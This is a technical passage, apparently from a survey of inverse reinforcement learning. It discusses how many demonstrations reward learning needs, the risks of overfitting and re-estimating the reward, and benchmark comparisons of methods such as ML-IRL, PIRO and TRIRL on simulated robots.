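With few demonstrations, this is the same weakness as in TRIRL's classifier, which cannot tell a forbidden street from one the driver didn't need. The nested loop cannot fully solve this problem either, but its policy generates useful negative examples by going wherever the current reward is too high. Without a policy, someone has to find those errors another way. The paper's suggestions include attackers trained by reinforcement learning and policies run in simulated environments, so the audit would require some of the policy search that the paper removes from reward learning.

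## How many demonstrations are needed, and what re-estimating the reward changes

If the reward function is simple and every update reuses the same demonstrations, a learner needs no more demonstrations to update the reward a thousand times than to update it once. The number of demonstrations needed can change if each update uses new ones, if the reward function is complex enough to fit chance details in the recordings, or if the learner can choose what the expert demonstrates next.

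### Three sources of error

A learner that tries to match an expert knows neither of the two returns it is comparing. In place of the expert's expected return $J(\pi_E,r)$, it has an average over the demonstrations, $\hat J_E(r)$. In place of its own expected return $J(\pi,r)$, it has an average over its own runs, $\hat J_\pi(r)$. The imitation gap under any reward $r$ is therefore a sum of three differences:

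$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r) = \underbrace{J(\pi_E,r)-\hat J_E(r)}_{\text{few demonstrations}} + \underbrace{\hat J_E(r)-\hat J_\pi(r)}_{\text{unfinished optimisation}} + \underbrace{\hat J_\pi(r)-J(\pi,r)}_{\text{limited interaction}}.$$

In the two-action example, suppose A earns 1 point and B earns nothing. The expert picks A 80% of the time but, by chance, picked it in only 75% of the recordings. The learner picks A 70% of the time, but the estimate from its latest runs is 73%. The gap of 0.10 between the expert's and learner's average rewards then consists of 0.05 from the demonstrations, 0.02 from optimisation and 0.03 from interaction. More reward and policy updates would bring the learner to 75%, but only more demonstrations could correct that target to 80%. More runs would correct the 73% estimate and also help with optimisation, because the policy search needs them.

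Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, divide the error more finely. Their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert if

$$3\varepsilon' + 2\varepsilon_F + \varepsilon_P + 2\varepsilon_H + \frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon'$ covers the sampling error in the demonstrations and the unfinished reward updates, $\varepsilon_P$ is the policy search's shortfall in each round, $\varepsilon_F$ is the error in measuring the learner's own feature totals, and $\varepsilon_H$ comes from cutting recordings short. $\varepsilon_R$ measures how badly the features represent the true reward. If the driver dislikes tunnels and the features include only minutes and tolls, more demonstrations will not reduce this error.

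Some published sample counts that look like counts of demonstrations are counts of interactions with the environment. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) shows that on the order of $n^2 \log(nk)$ samples are enough to find a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal in a problem with $n$ states and $k$ actions. But it assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy and uses the samples to estimate the transition probabilities. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) bounds the two counts separately. The number of demonstrations depends on the number of candidate rewards, and the number of interactions depends on the number of candidate models of the environment.

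### One dataset for every update

The number of demonstrations needed for a linear reward follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent measurements lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from its expected value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

Suppose there are 10 features, with each drive's discounted feature totals multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that they lie between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of the 10 recorded averages is off by more than 0.1 is at most 10 times the chance for one of them. For 95% confidence, the learner needs

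$$20\,e^{-0.02n} \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 400}{0.02} \approx 300.$$

If a reward is a weighted sum of these features, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1, then the error in the expert's recorded return is the same weighted sum of the 10 feature errors, so it is also at most 0.1. This bound holds for all such rewards at once, including one the learner chose after studying the recordings. So 300 demonstrations are enough no matter how many times the learner updates the reward.

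Abbeel and Ng used this argument in 2004, and Syed and Schapire's bound has the same form. With $k$ features and a failure probability of $\delta$, Abbeel and Ng need

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations and on the order of $\frac{k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{k}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ reward updates. Syed and Schapire need

$$m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}, \qquad T \ge \frac{9\ln k}{2(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2},$$

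where $T$ is the number of updates. In both papers the number of updates is missing from the formula for demonstrations. The table applies the bounds, with the constants from the proofs, to a rescaled error $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ of 0.1 at 95% confidence, assuming perfect policy searches and exact measurements of the learner's behaviour.

| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, reward updates | 33,000 | 5.2 million |
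| Abbeel and Ng, demonstrations | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, reward updates | 9,300 | 28,000 |
| Syed and Schapire, demonstrations | 10,800 | 19,100 |
| Hoeffding's inequality alone, demonstrations | 300 | 530 |

Abbeel and Ng's count grows so quickly because they require the whole list of feature totals to be close in Euclidean distance, which forces each feature to be about $\sqrt{k}$ times more accurate. Syed and Schapire only require the largest error in any one feature to be small. Syed and Schapire believe their analysis would also apply to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so the saving in demonstrations comes from a better proof. Most of the remaining difference from 300 comes from different conventions. Syed and Schapire let sampling account for only a third of the allowed error, which multiplies the count by 9, and their features range from −1 to 1, which multiplies it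 by 4.

Knowledge about the reward can replace demonstrations. If the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire's learner can outperform the expert. It can also run without demonstrations, in which case it finds the policy that does best under the least favourable weights.

In practice the counts can be far smaller. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments used 30 updates and one two-minute drive. That drive counts as a single measurement in the bound, but it contained 1,200 recorded moments and many encounters with other cars on a busy highway.

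### A new batch for every update

Suppose instead that the learner discards its demonstrations after every update and collects a new batch. Over 100 updates it measures 10 features 100 times, so 1,000 averages have to be accurate instead of 10. Each batch then needs $\ln(40{,}000)/0.02$, or about 530 demonstrations, for a total of 53,000. The number needed per batch grows only logarithmically with the number of averages, so each batch is less than twice as large as the single dataset, and nearly all of the increase comes from discarding data. If the learner pooled all 53,000 demonstrations, the same inequality would put the error below 0.008.

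Learning from new data can take little computation if each update does not have to be accurate by itself. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that uses each demonstration for a single update, in one pass, and relies on errors cancelling over many updates. With $m$ demonstrations from an optimal expert, its shortfall is of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate rewards. The result covers tasks with a single decision, such as answering a question, and also holds when the choice of each demonstration depends on earlier ones.

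ML-IRL, the single-loop method described earlier, also uses one expert trajectory per update, but it draws each one from a stored set of recordings. The errors from individual draws therefore cancel out around the average of those recordings. In the example above, ML-IRL would settle at 75% no matter how many times it drew.

### When the recordings suggest the features

The guarantee for a fixed dataset depends on choosing the features in advance. A neural network instead learns its features during training, from the same demonstrations that are later used to measure them.

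Suppose there are 100 recorded drives and 101 yes-or-no facts about each that have nothing to do with the driver's goals, such as whether it began in an even-numbered minute. Each fact is true half the time, independently of the others. For each fact, the learner finds the more common answer in the recordings, which by chance holds for 54% of the drives on average. The learner then defines a new feature, which is 1 if a drive has the more common answer for most of the 101 facts. About 79% of the recorded drives have this feature, but only 50% of the driver's future drives will. This error of 0.29 exceeds the bound of 0.21 that Hoeffding's inequality would give, with 95% confidence, for every error among 102 features fixed in advance.

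A linear reward could not have produced an error this large, because the average of the 101 facts, each counted in its more common direction, is off by only 0.04. The majority vote combines many small chance errors into a large one, and a discriminator that found this vote would reward the policy for imitating those errors.

In principle, a bound that covers every possible network would restore the guarantee. But a network with 5,000 32-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{160{,}000}$ rewards, and covering them all with Hoeffding's inequality requires 5.5 million demonstrations.

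Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied this problem for statistics in general. An analyst has $n$ random samples and asks for the averages of many functions, choosing each function after seeing the earlier answers. They showed that a procedure based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one sample can influence an answer, can accurately answer a number of these questions exponential in $n$. Frequent re-estimation is therefore not harmful in itself, even when the questions depend on the data.

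This result does not cover GAIL or similar methods as people normally run them, because their discriminators train directly on the recordings. It is also of little use when $n$ is three. With more data, a simpler safeguard is to set some drives aside and use them only once, at the end. A hundred such drives would measure the majority-vote feature to within 0.14 with 95% confidence, which is enough to show that the 79% arose by chance.

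### Asking for new demonstrations between updates

Re-estimating the reward can reduce the number of demonstrations if the learner uses the new estimate to choose its next query. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person whose private reward $\theta_\star$ stays the same across many tasks, each of which adds its own known reward. For example, a driver might always dislike tunnels, while the destination changes daily.

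If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the reward by binary search. Amin and colleagues let the person choose in each state between staying there and moving to a reference state worth zero. The learner adds a known bonus to staying. If the person stays, their private reward for staying plus the bonus is at least zero, and if they leave, it is at most zero. The learner then varies the bonus so that each answer halves the range of possible rewards, whereas repeating the same bonus would only get the same answer. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven demonstrations locate the reward to within 0.01.

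The seven demonstrations can cover any number of states because Amin and colleagues count a full description of the person's behaviour, from every starting state, as one demonstration. A recorded run would show that behaviour from only one starting state, so a task with a thousand states would take thousands of runs.

When the learner cannot choose the tasks, it keeps a set of rewards that are still possible, enclosed in an ellipsoid, and acts on the reward at the centre. Each time it falls short of the person by more than $\varepsilon$, the new demonstration rules out the rewards on one side of a cut through the centre, and the learner encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. With $d$ reward parameters, the number of mistakes is at most

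$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 10 parameters and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, this is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary who picks the tasks can force on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, so the worst-case number of mistakes must grow with the number of parameters. The learner only needs demonstrations for tasks that are new to it. If every task is the same, one demonstration is enough, although many rewards remain possible.

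When each demonstration is a single recorded run, updating the reward estimate after every mistake is risky, because one unusual run can put the cut in the wrong place and permanently rule out the true reward. Amin and colleagues therefore have the learner re-estimate the reward less often, making one cut from the average of a batch of mistakes. The total number of mistakes then grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, instead of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

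They also have the person start the demonstration from the state where the learner made its mistake, because a run from the usual starting point might never reach that state.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) considers a learner that must also discover how the environment works. The expert recommends an action in each state the learner visits, but recommendations alone can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, a person might prefer a treasure to a carrot but recommend the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that has not tried the paths would conclude that the person prefers carrots.

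The paper's algorithm, AceIRL, calculates how uncertain the reward is in each state, given what it knows about the expert and the transitions, and explores where that uncertainty matters most. It then re-estimates the reward and plans the next exploration. In the worst case, AceIRL needs about as many samples as a learner that can query any state directly. If that learner queries uniformly, the paper's bound is of order $H^5R^2SA/\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $R$ the largest reward, $S$ and $A$ the numbers of states and actions, and $\varepsilon$ the allowed error. With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and rewards up to 1, allowing an error of 1 in a maximum total reward of 10 gives 40 million samples, ignoring constants. The aim is more ambitious than imitation because the learner has to recover the whole set of rewards that fit the expert. AceIRL can do much better when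 poor actions are clearly worse than good ones, and it outperformed simpler exploration strategies in simulations.

### Five demonstrations that agree

With very few demonstrations and no limit on the reward, each update can make the result worse. In the two-action example, an expert who chooses A 80% of the time gives five demonstrations of A in a row with probability $0.8^5 = 0.33$. Every update then widens the reward gap, as it does with three demonstrations that agree. The table shows gradient steps of size 1, starting from a gap of zero, with a fully trained policy at each step.

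| Reward updates | Reward gap $\theta$ | Policy picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 80% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 91% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |

After four updates the learner happens to be almost exactly right, since the true gap is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Further updates reduce the optimisation error but move the policy towards the five recordings and away from the expert. This is consistent with the guarantee for a fixed dataset, because the recorded rate is 20 percentage points too high and the policy's error approaches 20 points without exceeding it.

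The error in the learned reward has no such limit, which matters when circumstances change. If A became 5 points less attractive, the expert would pick it 3% of the time, but a policy trained on the learned gap of 6.9 would still pick it 87% of the time.

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. It works like a preference for rewards close to the initial one, but choosing when to stop is difficult. A learner would normally hold back some demonstrations and stop when the policy begins to predict them less well. Here the held-back demonstrations would also all be A, so the policy would keep predicting them better and training would never stop.

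Limiting the reward is more predictable. Capping the gap at 3 keeps the policy at 95% or below, while a penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$ stops the gap at about 1.63 and the policy at 84%. But the penalty should shrink as the dataset grows. If it stayed fixed, it would hold the policy at 71% even with unlimited demonstrations showing the correct rate of 80%.

### Planning less far ahead

Another way to prevent overfitting is to train with a smaller discount factor than the expert's, so that the learner looks less far ahead. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two grid worlds and two worlds in which rewards depend on nearby objects. They counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. By this measure, the best discount factor was below the true value of 0.99 for both IRL methods and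 every amount of expert data they tested.

The learner can find a good discount factor by cross-validation. In experiments, it trained on 80% of the recorded state-action pairs with each of 20 candidate values, then kept the value whose policy best predicted the remaining 20%. This worked nearly as well as choosing the value with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

Their theory is weaker than these results. It bounds the loss by a term for overfitting, which grows with the learner's discount factor $\gamma$, plus a term for short-sightedness, which shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches the true value $\gamma_0$:

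$$\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|\mathcal S||\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R.$$

$N$ is the number of recorded state-action pairs, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that some reward can make optimal. The paper argues that $|\Pi_\gamma|$ rises from 1 at a discount factor of zero to nearly all policies as the discount factor approaches 1. This conflicts with its own definition, because $|\Pi_\gamma|$ already includes every policy at a discount factor of zero. Any policy is optimal there if the reward is 1 for the action it chooses in each state and 0 for the others.

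The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ still favours short horizons, but the bound is too loose to use for choosing one. If rewards go up to 1, the largest possible loss is 100. If the logarithm is only 10 and there are 8,000 recorded pairs, the bound is lowest at a discount factor of 0.9, where it equals 95, just below that largest possible loss.

The experiments also contradict the bound's simplest prediction, that the best horizon grows steadily with the data. The best discount factor was high with very little data, fell as data increased, and later rose again. The paper suggests that a learner with almost no recordings has to look ahead to infer anything about states it has not seen. A learner with three drives may therefore benefit from a long horizon, and it has hardly any data to spare for cross-validation.

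### Whether longer tasks need more demonstrations

The oldest argument for IRL over behaviour cloning is that a cloned policy's errors compound as tasks get longer. Two theoretical papers refine this argument. One explains why adversarial imitation can work with very few demonstrations, and the other shows that cloning is better than commonly thought.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, begin by observing that older bounds are uninformative when data are scarce. With $|\mathcal S|$ states, $N$ demonstrations and $H$ steps worth up to 1 point each, the usual argument limits the gap between expert and learner to about $H\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$. If $N$ is smaller than $|\mathcal S|$, this exceeds $H$, the most the learner could lose.

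A much better bound, of order $\min\{1, \sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}\}$, can be proved for tasks in which any wrong action can lead to a bad state with no reward and no way out, as when a walking robot falls over. Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. On a task of 1,000 steps, the learner scores at most about one point less than the expert, even with a single demonstration.

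To see why, imagine a city where every wrong turn leads to a dead end, and where traffic sometimes diverts the driver onto streets that aren't in the recordings. A cloned policy has nothing to copy on those streets. A learner that matches occupancy measures, and knows how the streets connect, also tries to match the later parts of the recorded drives. It can't do that from a dead end, so it takes the turn that leads back to the recorded route, as the expert would. Only the last decision has no later steps to guide it, and a mistake there lowers the score by one point.

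Xu, Li and colleagues also describe tasks without this help. If an action never affects which state comes next, later recordings contain no information about earlier choices, and the task splits into $H$ separate problems. The gap can then be of order $H\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$. With 1,000 steps, 100 states and 10,000 demonstrations, that is about 100 points, compared with 0.1 in the favourable case. Most driving lies between the two, since a wrong turn usually adds a few minutes. Both results assume a deterministic expert and a learner that matches the recorded occupancies as closely as possible at every step, so they leave out optimisation error.

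*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can also avoid dependence on the horizon. Suppose the expert is deterministic and its policy belongs to a finite set $\Pi$ of candidates. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a run with probability $p$ would agree with all $n$ recorded runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that agrees with all the recorded runs has $p \le \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. If the total reward of a run is between 0 and $R$, such a candidate loses at most $Rp$ on average relative to the expert. With a million candidates, 300 demonstrations and 95% confidence, this loss is under 6% of $R$, however long the task is.

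The loss grew quadratically in the earlier example of the cloned driver because that driver's error rate per junction was fixed. Here, recordings of longer trips contain more junctions to learn from, so the same number of recordings produces a lower error rate per junction. The quadratic growth returns if each step has a separate policy that learns nothing from the other steps. If every step can earn a point, $R$ itself grows with the horizon, and the loss grows linearly. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the cloned policy's normalised loss did not increase with the length of the task.

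The bound depends on using logarithmic loss, which maximum likelihood minimises, and on having the expert's policy among the candidates. The second condition fails when, for example, a robot has shorter legs than its teacher and so cannot copy the teacher's movements exactly.

### Simple rewards and simple policies

The remaining differences between bounds come mostly from how random the expert is and what each theorem assumes to be simple. The table compares several results with total reward scaled to between 0 and 1, omitting constants and most logarithms. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the expert's return.

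| Result | Expert | What has to be simple | Demonstrations for an error of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire | any | reward with $k$ features | $\log k/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Foster and colleagues | deterministic | policy | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
| Foster and colleagues | random | policy | $\sigma^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Li and colleagues | random | reward | $\sigma^2\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
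| Joshi and colleagues, one decision | optimal | reward | $\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/\varepsilon$ |

The last column shows that learning from a more predictable expert takes fewer demonstrations. Bounds that contain the variance are called second-order bounds. If the return's standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the largest possible on this scale, the leading term falls by a factor of 25. At zero variance, the leading term disappears, but Foster and colleagues prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations can still be necessary.

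Li and colleagues show that their bound's dependence on the variance and on $\varepsilon$ cannot be improved, which leaves open only whether the factor $\log|\mathcal R|$ is necessary. Their algorithm also shows, for a wider range of rewards, that the reward can be re-estimated in every round without the number of demonstrations needed growing with the number of rounds. Each round compares the learner's runs with the same stored demonstrations.

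Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain an error of order $1/n$ from $n$ demonstrations, even though their expert acts randomly. This is consistent with the table's $1/\sqrt n$ rate because they measure the error as a KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of the distance between policies. In the two-action example, 100 demonstrations typically leave an error of 4 percentage points in the probability of A and a KL divergence of 0.005. With 400 demonstrations, the error in the probability halves and the divergence falls to a quarter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound for deterministic transitions when the expert fits the model.

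Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail when only the reward is simple. Suppose there are two candidate rewards for trips all over the city. Under the first, only the bridge is acceptable, and under the second, the bridge and the tunnel are equally good. Every recorded trip uses the bridge. A policy that takes the bridge on the recorded trips and the tunnel on all others is optimal under the second reward and fits the data perfectly, so maximum likelihood may select it. A learner that considers both rewards would take the bridge on every trip, which is acceptable under either.

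Maximum-entropy IRL also maximises likelihood, but it avoids this failure because each reward has only one soft-optimal policy. Under the second reward, that policy takes the tunnel half the time, so ten recorded trips over the bridge would have a probability of about 0.1%. But the method assumes that an indifferent expert chooses at random, so a driver who always takes the bridge out of habit would seem to strongly prefer it.

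*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a case where any method that learns from recordings alone needs a number of demonstrations that grows in proportion to the number of states, even though the expert's value function belongs to a small set. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' bound, which depends on the logarithm of the number of possible expert policies. In the 2026 paper's construction, knowing the right action at one starting state doesn't help predict the right action at another, so each added state doubles the number of possible policies and the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of states.

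A simple reward is most valuable in tasks like this. Suppose a city has 1,000 houses, and at each one only one of two turns, left or right, leads to the station. Three hundred drives from houses chosen at random leave about 740 houses unrecorded, and a cloned policy can only guess there. If there are few candidate rewards, and the recorded drives identify the one that rewards reaching the station quickly, the learner can find the correct turn at the other houses by trying both.

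## Tests with a single expert trajectory

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The five standard robots are the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, Half-Cheetah, the four-legged Ant and Humanoid, and they earn reward mainly for moving forward or staying upright. Researchers first train an expert on the true reward with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and record its runs. They then hide that reward from the learner and use it only to score the finished policy.

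"One demonstration" in these tests is typically a run of 1,000 steps, so it contains 1,000 state-action pairs. A walking robot repeats its stride many times in such a run, so the learner sees the same movement from many slightly different positions. The number of demonstrations alone can therefore be a misleading measure of how much data the learner has. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) gave each learner 11 trajectories but kept only every 20th pair. For full-length runs, that leaves 550 pairs, about half as many as in one complete trajectory.

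### The first test of the single-loop method

Zeng and colleagues gave ML-IRL one expert trajectory per robot. They trained each learner with six random seeds and averaged the scores of 20 runs of each finished policy. When the reward depended on both states and actions, ML-IRL reached 80–87% of the expert's score on four robots and 98% on Humanoid. Behaviour cloning never exceeded 13%, and GAIL ranged from 19% on Ant to 78% on Hopper.

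The closest competitor was f-IRL, a 2020 method that adjusts a reward on states until the learner visits them as often as the expert does. The better of ML-IRL's two versions beat f-IRL on every robot, but the difference exceeded the reported margins of error only on Ant. The experiments with f-IRL also used a single loop, so ML-IRL's small lead is not evidence for single loops in general.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with five and ten trajectories. With ten, GAIL's score on Ant rose from 1,154 to 4,234, while ML-IRL's rose only from 4,984 to 5,012. On Walker, ML-IRL's score fell, though by less than the margin of error. Its remaining shortfall therefore probably comes from unfinished optimisation. Training stopped after two million environment interactions, or one million on Hopper.

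The true reward on Humanoid includes 5 points for every step on which the robot has not fallen, so about 5,000 of the expert's 5,351 points are for staying upright. A learner can score nearly as well without walking much like the expert, so the 98% is less impressive than it looks.

Some learned rewards also favour staying upright, whatever the expert did. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, so a learner earns more by making the run last longer. Orsini and colleagues found that this formula did much better than the alternatives on tasks where a fall ends the run. The advantage disappeared when the algorithm also learned a reward for the state after the run ends, and they concluded that much of the earlier success came from the bias towards longer runs rather than from imitation.

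### The same methods tested again

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested PIRO against 12 other methods, with five runs per task and again one trajectory per standard robot. They say they used the same demonstrations for these robots as Zeng and colleagues. The table shows the 2022 and 2025 scores side by side. Asterisks mark scores that Zeng and colleagues copied from the IQ-Learn paper because they could not reproduce them.

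| Method | Test | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2022 | 3,593 | 5,098 | 5,344 | 5,926 | 5,351 |
| Expert | 2025 | 3,633 | 12,266 | 5,525 | 5,926 | 5,501 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2022 | 20 | −2 | −14 | 760 | 78 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2025 | 1,034 | 221 | 384 | 1,632 | 418 |
| GAIL | 2022 | 2,816 | 3,302 | 1,113 | 1,154 | 3,016 |
| GAIL | 2025 | 3,536 | 1,299 | 4,158 | 997 | 508 |
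| IQ-Learn | 2022 | 2,981 | 4,176 | 3,961 | 4,363* | 5,227* |
| IQ-Learn | 2025 | 3,425 | 3,826 | 3,023 | 3,590 | 1,848 |
| f-IRL | 2022 | 3,075 | 4,376 | 4,464 | 4,572 | 5,244 |
| f-IRL | 2025 | 362 | −1 | 244 | 980 | 470 |
| ML-IRL | 2022 | 3,122 | 4,087 | 4,505 | 4,984 | 5,241 |
| ML-IRL | 2025 | 3,316 | 11,873 | 4,795 | 5,383 | 5,573 |
| PIRO | 2025 | 3,362 | 12,587 | 5,644 | 5,967 | 5,955 |

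The two Half-Cheetah experts' scores differ so much that the experts are very unlikely to be the same policy, regardless of how the 2025 paper describes its demonstrations. On Ant, the experts' scores agree, so the demonstrations probably match too, yet f-IRL's score falls from 4,572 to 980. On Humanoid, f-IRL's score falls from 5,244 to 470 and GAIL's from 3,016 to 508, but GAIL's score on Walker nearly quadruples.

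These differences are far larger than most differences between methods within either paper. Chen and colleagues kept each method's original settings except for batch size and length of training, which they made the same for all. A method tuned for other values can fail with these. The Ant scores look like failures of this kind. GAIL, AIRL, f-IRL and P²IL all scored between 976 and 997, and the Ant robot can score about 1,000 by standing still, because it gets about one point per step for not falling.

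A low score for a baseline may therefore only mean that a particular implementation of it did not work. f-IRL nearly matched the best method in the 2022 table but came close to last in the 2025 table, so neither table is enough to rank these methods. A collapsed baseline also doesn't show that adversarial training is inherently unstable. The evidence for ML-IRL's own result is much stronger, because a second group using a different setup got it to between 87% and 101% of the expert's score on all five robots.

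PIRO's lead over ML-IRL is harder to interpret. It ranges from 1% to 18% across the five robots, and the table of scores omits the spread across the five runs. If PIRO's penalty on reward changes was inactive, as its published settings imply, something else produced the lead. One possible cause is the reward network, which has 128 units per hidden layer in PIRO and 64 in the original ML-IRL.

### Where the factor of 2.4 comes from

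Diwan and colleagues report that TRIRL outperformed earlier methods by a factor of 2.4, but this result comes from tests with more than one trajectory. They gave the learner 30 trajectories for each standard robot and for the Go2, a simulated four-legged robot. For walking and running with the G1 humanoid, they used about 35 and 9 motion-capture recordings, respectively, which showed states but no actions. They tuned every method separately for each task and ran 20 seeds, far more than in either of the other two papers.

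The factor is a ratio of interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, TRIRL scored 0.788, GAIL was next with 0.330, and AIRL scored 0.169. The baselines did not include ML-IRL, f-IRL or PIRO, so the paper does not show whether TRIRL beats the methods that did best in the other two papers.

The aggregate also leaves out Successor Feature Matching, a stronger competitor that appears in a separate table. This method matches the expert's long-run totals of learned features. It slightly beat TRIRL on Half-Cheetah, but TRIRL's average score across the five standard robots was 1.4 times as high (0.90 against 0.64).

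Diwan and colleagues also tested TRIRL with 1, 10 and 30 trajectories. They describe its performance with less data as roughly comparable to that of most earlier methods, so its higher scores do not show that it needs fewer demonstrations. It also used tens of millions of interactions on the standard robots, compared with two million for ML-IRL.

This paper has the best evidence of the three on stability. It plots every seed for Ant separately, whereas an average over seeds can hide fluctuations. TRIRL's runs rise almost steadily, while GAIL's fluctuate throughout training.

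### Few direct tests of the schedule

A direct test of an update schedule would vary only the number of policy steps per reward update, or the order of the updates, while keeping the method, the demonstrations and the number of interactions fixed. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report such a test. The sensitivity tests for PIRO vary only the settings of its penalty. ML-IRL, PIRO and TRIRL all update the reward and the policy in turn, so we cannot tell from their scores whether simultaneous updates would have done worse.

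Diwan and colleagues come closest, varying the ratio of discriminator steps to policy steps on Ant from 0.1 to 20. TRIRL performed well across the range, whereas GAIL was highly sensitive to the ratio and typically failed when the discriminator became nearly perfect.

They also varied the size of the proposed reward step:

| Proposed step | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
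| 0.4 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

A reward step almost a hundred times as large lowers the score by only 0.04 to 0.07 of the expert's score. TRIRL shrinks the proposed step to fit the policy, so this result does not show that large reward steps are safe in general. Diwan and colleagues found that versions without this correction did poorly, as did GAIL with the same limit on policy changes. These comparisons are the most direct support here for keeping the reward matched to the policy, although they test TRIRL's correction and not the slower reward updates of a two-timescale schedule.

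For adversarial methods, the published advice conflicts:

- *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) recommends training the policy about three times as fast as the discriminator, but giving the discriminator a large learning rate so that it can keep adapting to the policy.
- Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents with different settings. They found that the best learning rate for the discriminator may be 100 to 300 times *lower* than the policy's.
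- *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) varied how often the discriminator is updated. On Half-Cheetah and Walker, every 50 training steps was better than every 500 or 1,000, and every 10 brought no further gain. The paper concludes that frequent updates are better on all three of its tasks, yet it lists 1,000 as the best interval for the third, a robot arm called Reacher.

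The conflict may be smaller than it looks. How far a discriminator moves depends on its learning rate, number of steps and regularisation together, so a high value of one can offset a low value of another. Orsini and colleagues found a surprisingly strong interaction between regularisation and learning rate, and warn that experiments that vary one setting at a time can mislead. A ratio that works in one codebase is therefore a poor guide to what will work in another.

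They also started some learners from a cloned policy, which was much better than a random one. Its quality usually dropped quickly because the critic and discriminator guiding its first updates were still untrained. Starting from the cloned policy improved final performance very little in most environments.

### Mazes, a robot hand and poker

The standard robots only have to keep moving, but in AntMaze the four-legged robot also has to find its way through a maze. Chen and colleagues again used one trajectory per maze, each containing 700 to 1,000 state-action pairs. For a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen, they used ten human demonstrations totaling 2,000 pairs.

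| Task | Expert | PIRO | Best other method | ML-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 35.6 | 25.7 | 11.9 (HyPE) | 4.2 |
| Medium maze | 26.9 | 9.4 | 3.4 (IQ-Learn and one other) | 0.9 |
| Large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 3.4 (AIRL) | 0.3 |
| Hand and pen | 1,062.5 | 254.0 | 44.1 (cloning) | −251.2 |

PIRO scores highest on all four tasks but reaches only 35% of the expert's score in the medium maze and 24% with the pen. ML-IRL, which came close to the expert on every standard robot, fails on all four tasks. Success at learning a repeated stride from one trajectory evidently does not carry over to tasks where the learner has to find a route or handle an object. The gap between PIRO and ML-IRL is also much wider here than on the standard robots, so it is more important to know whether PIRO's penalty was active.

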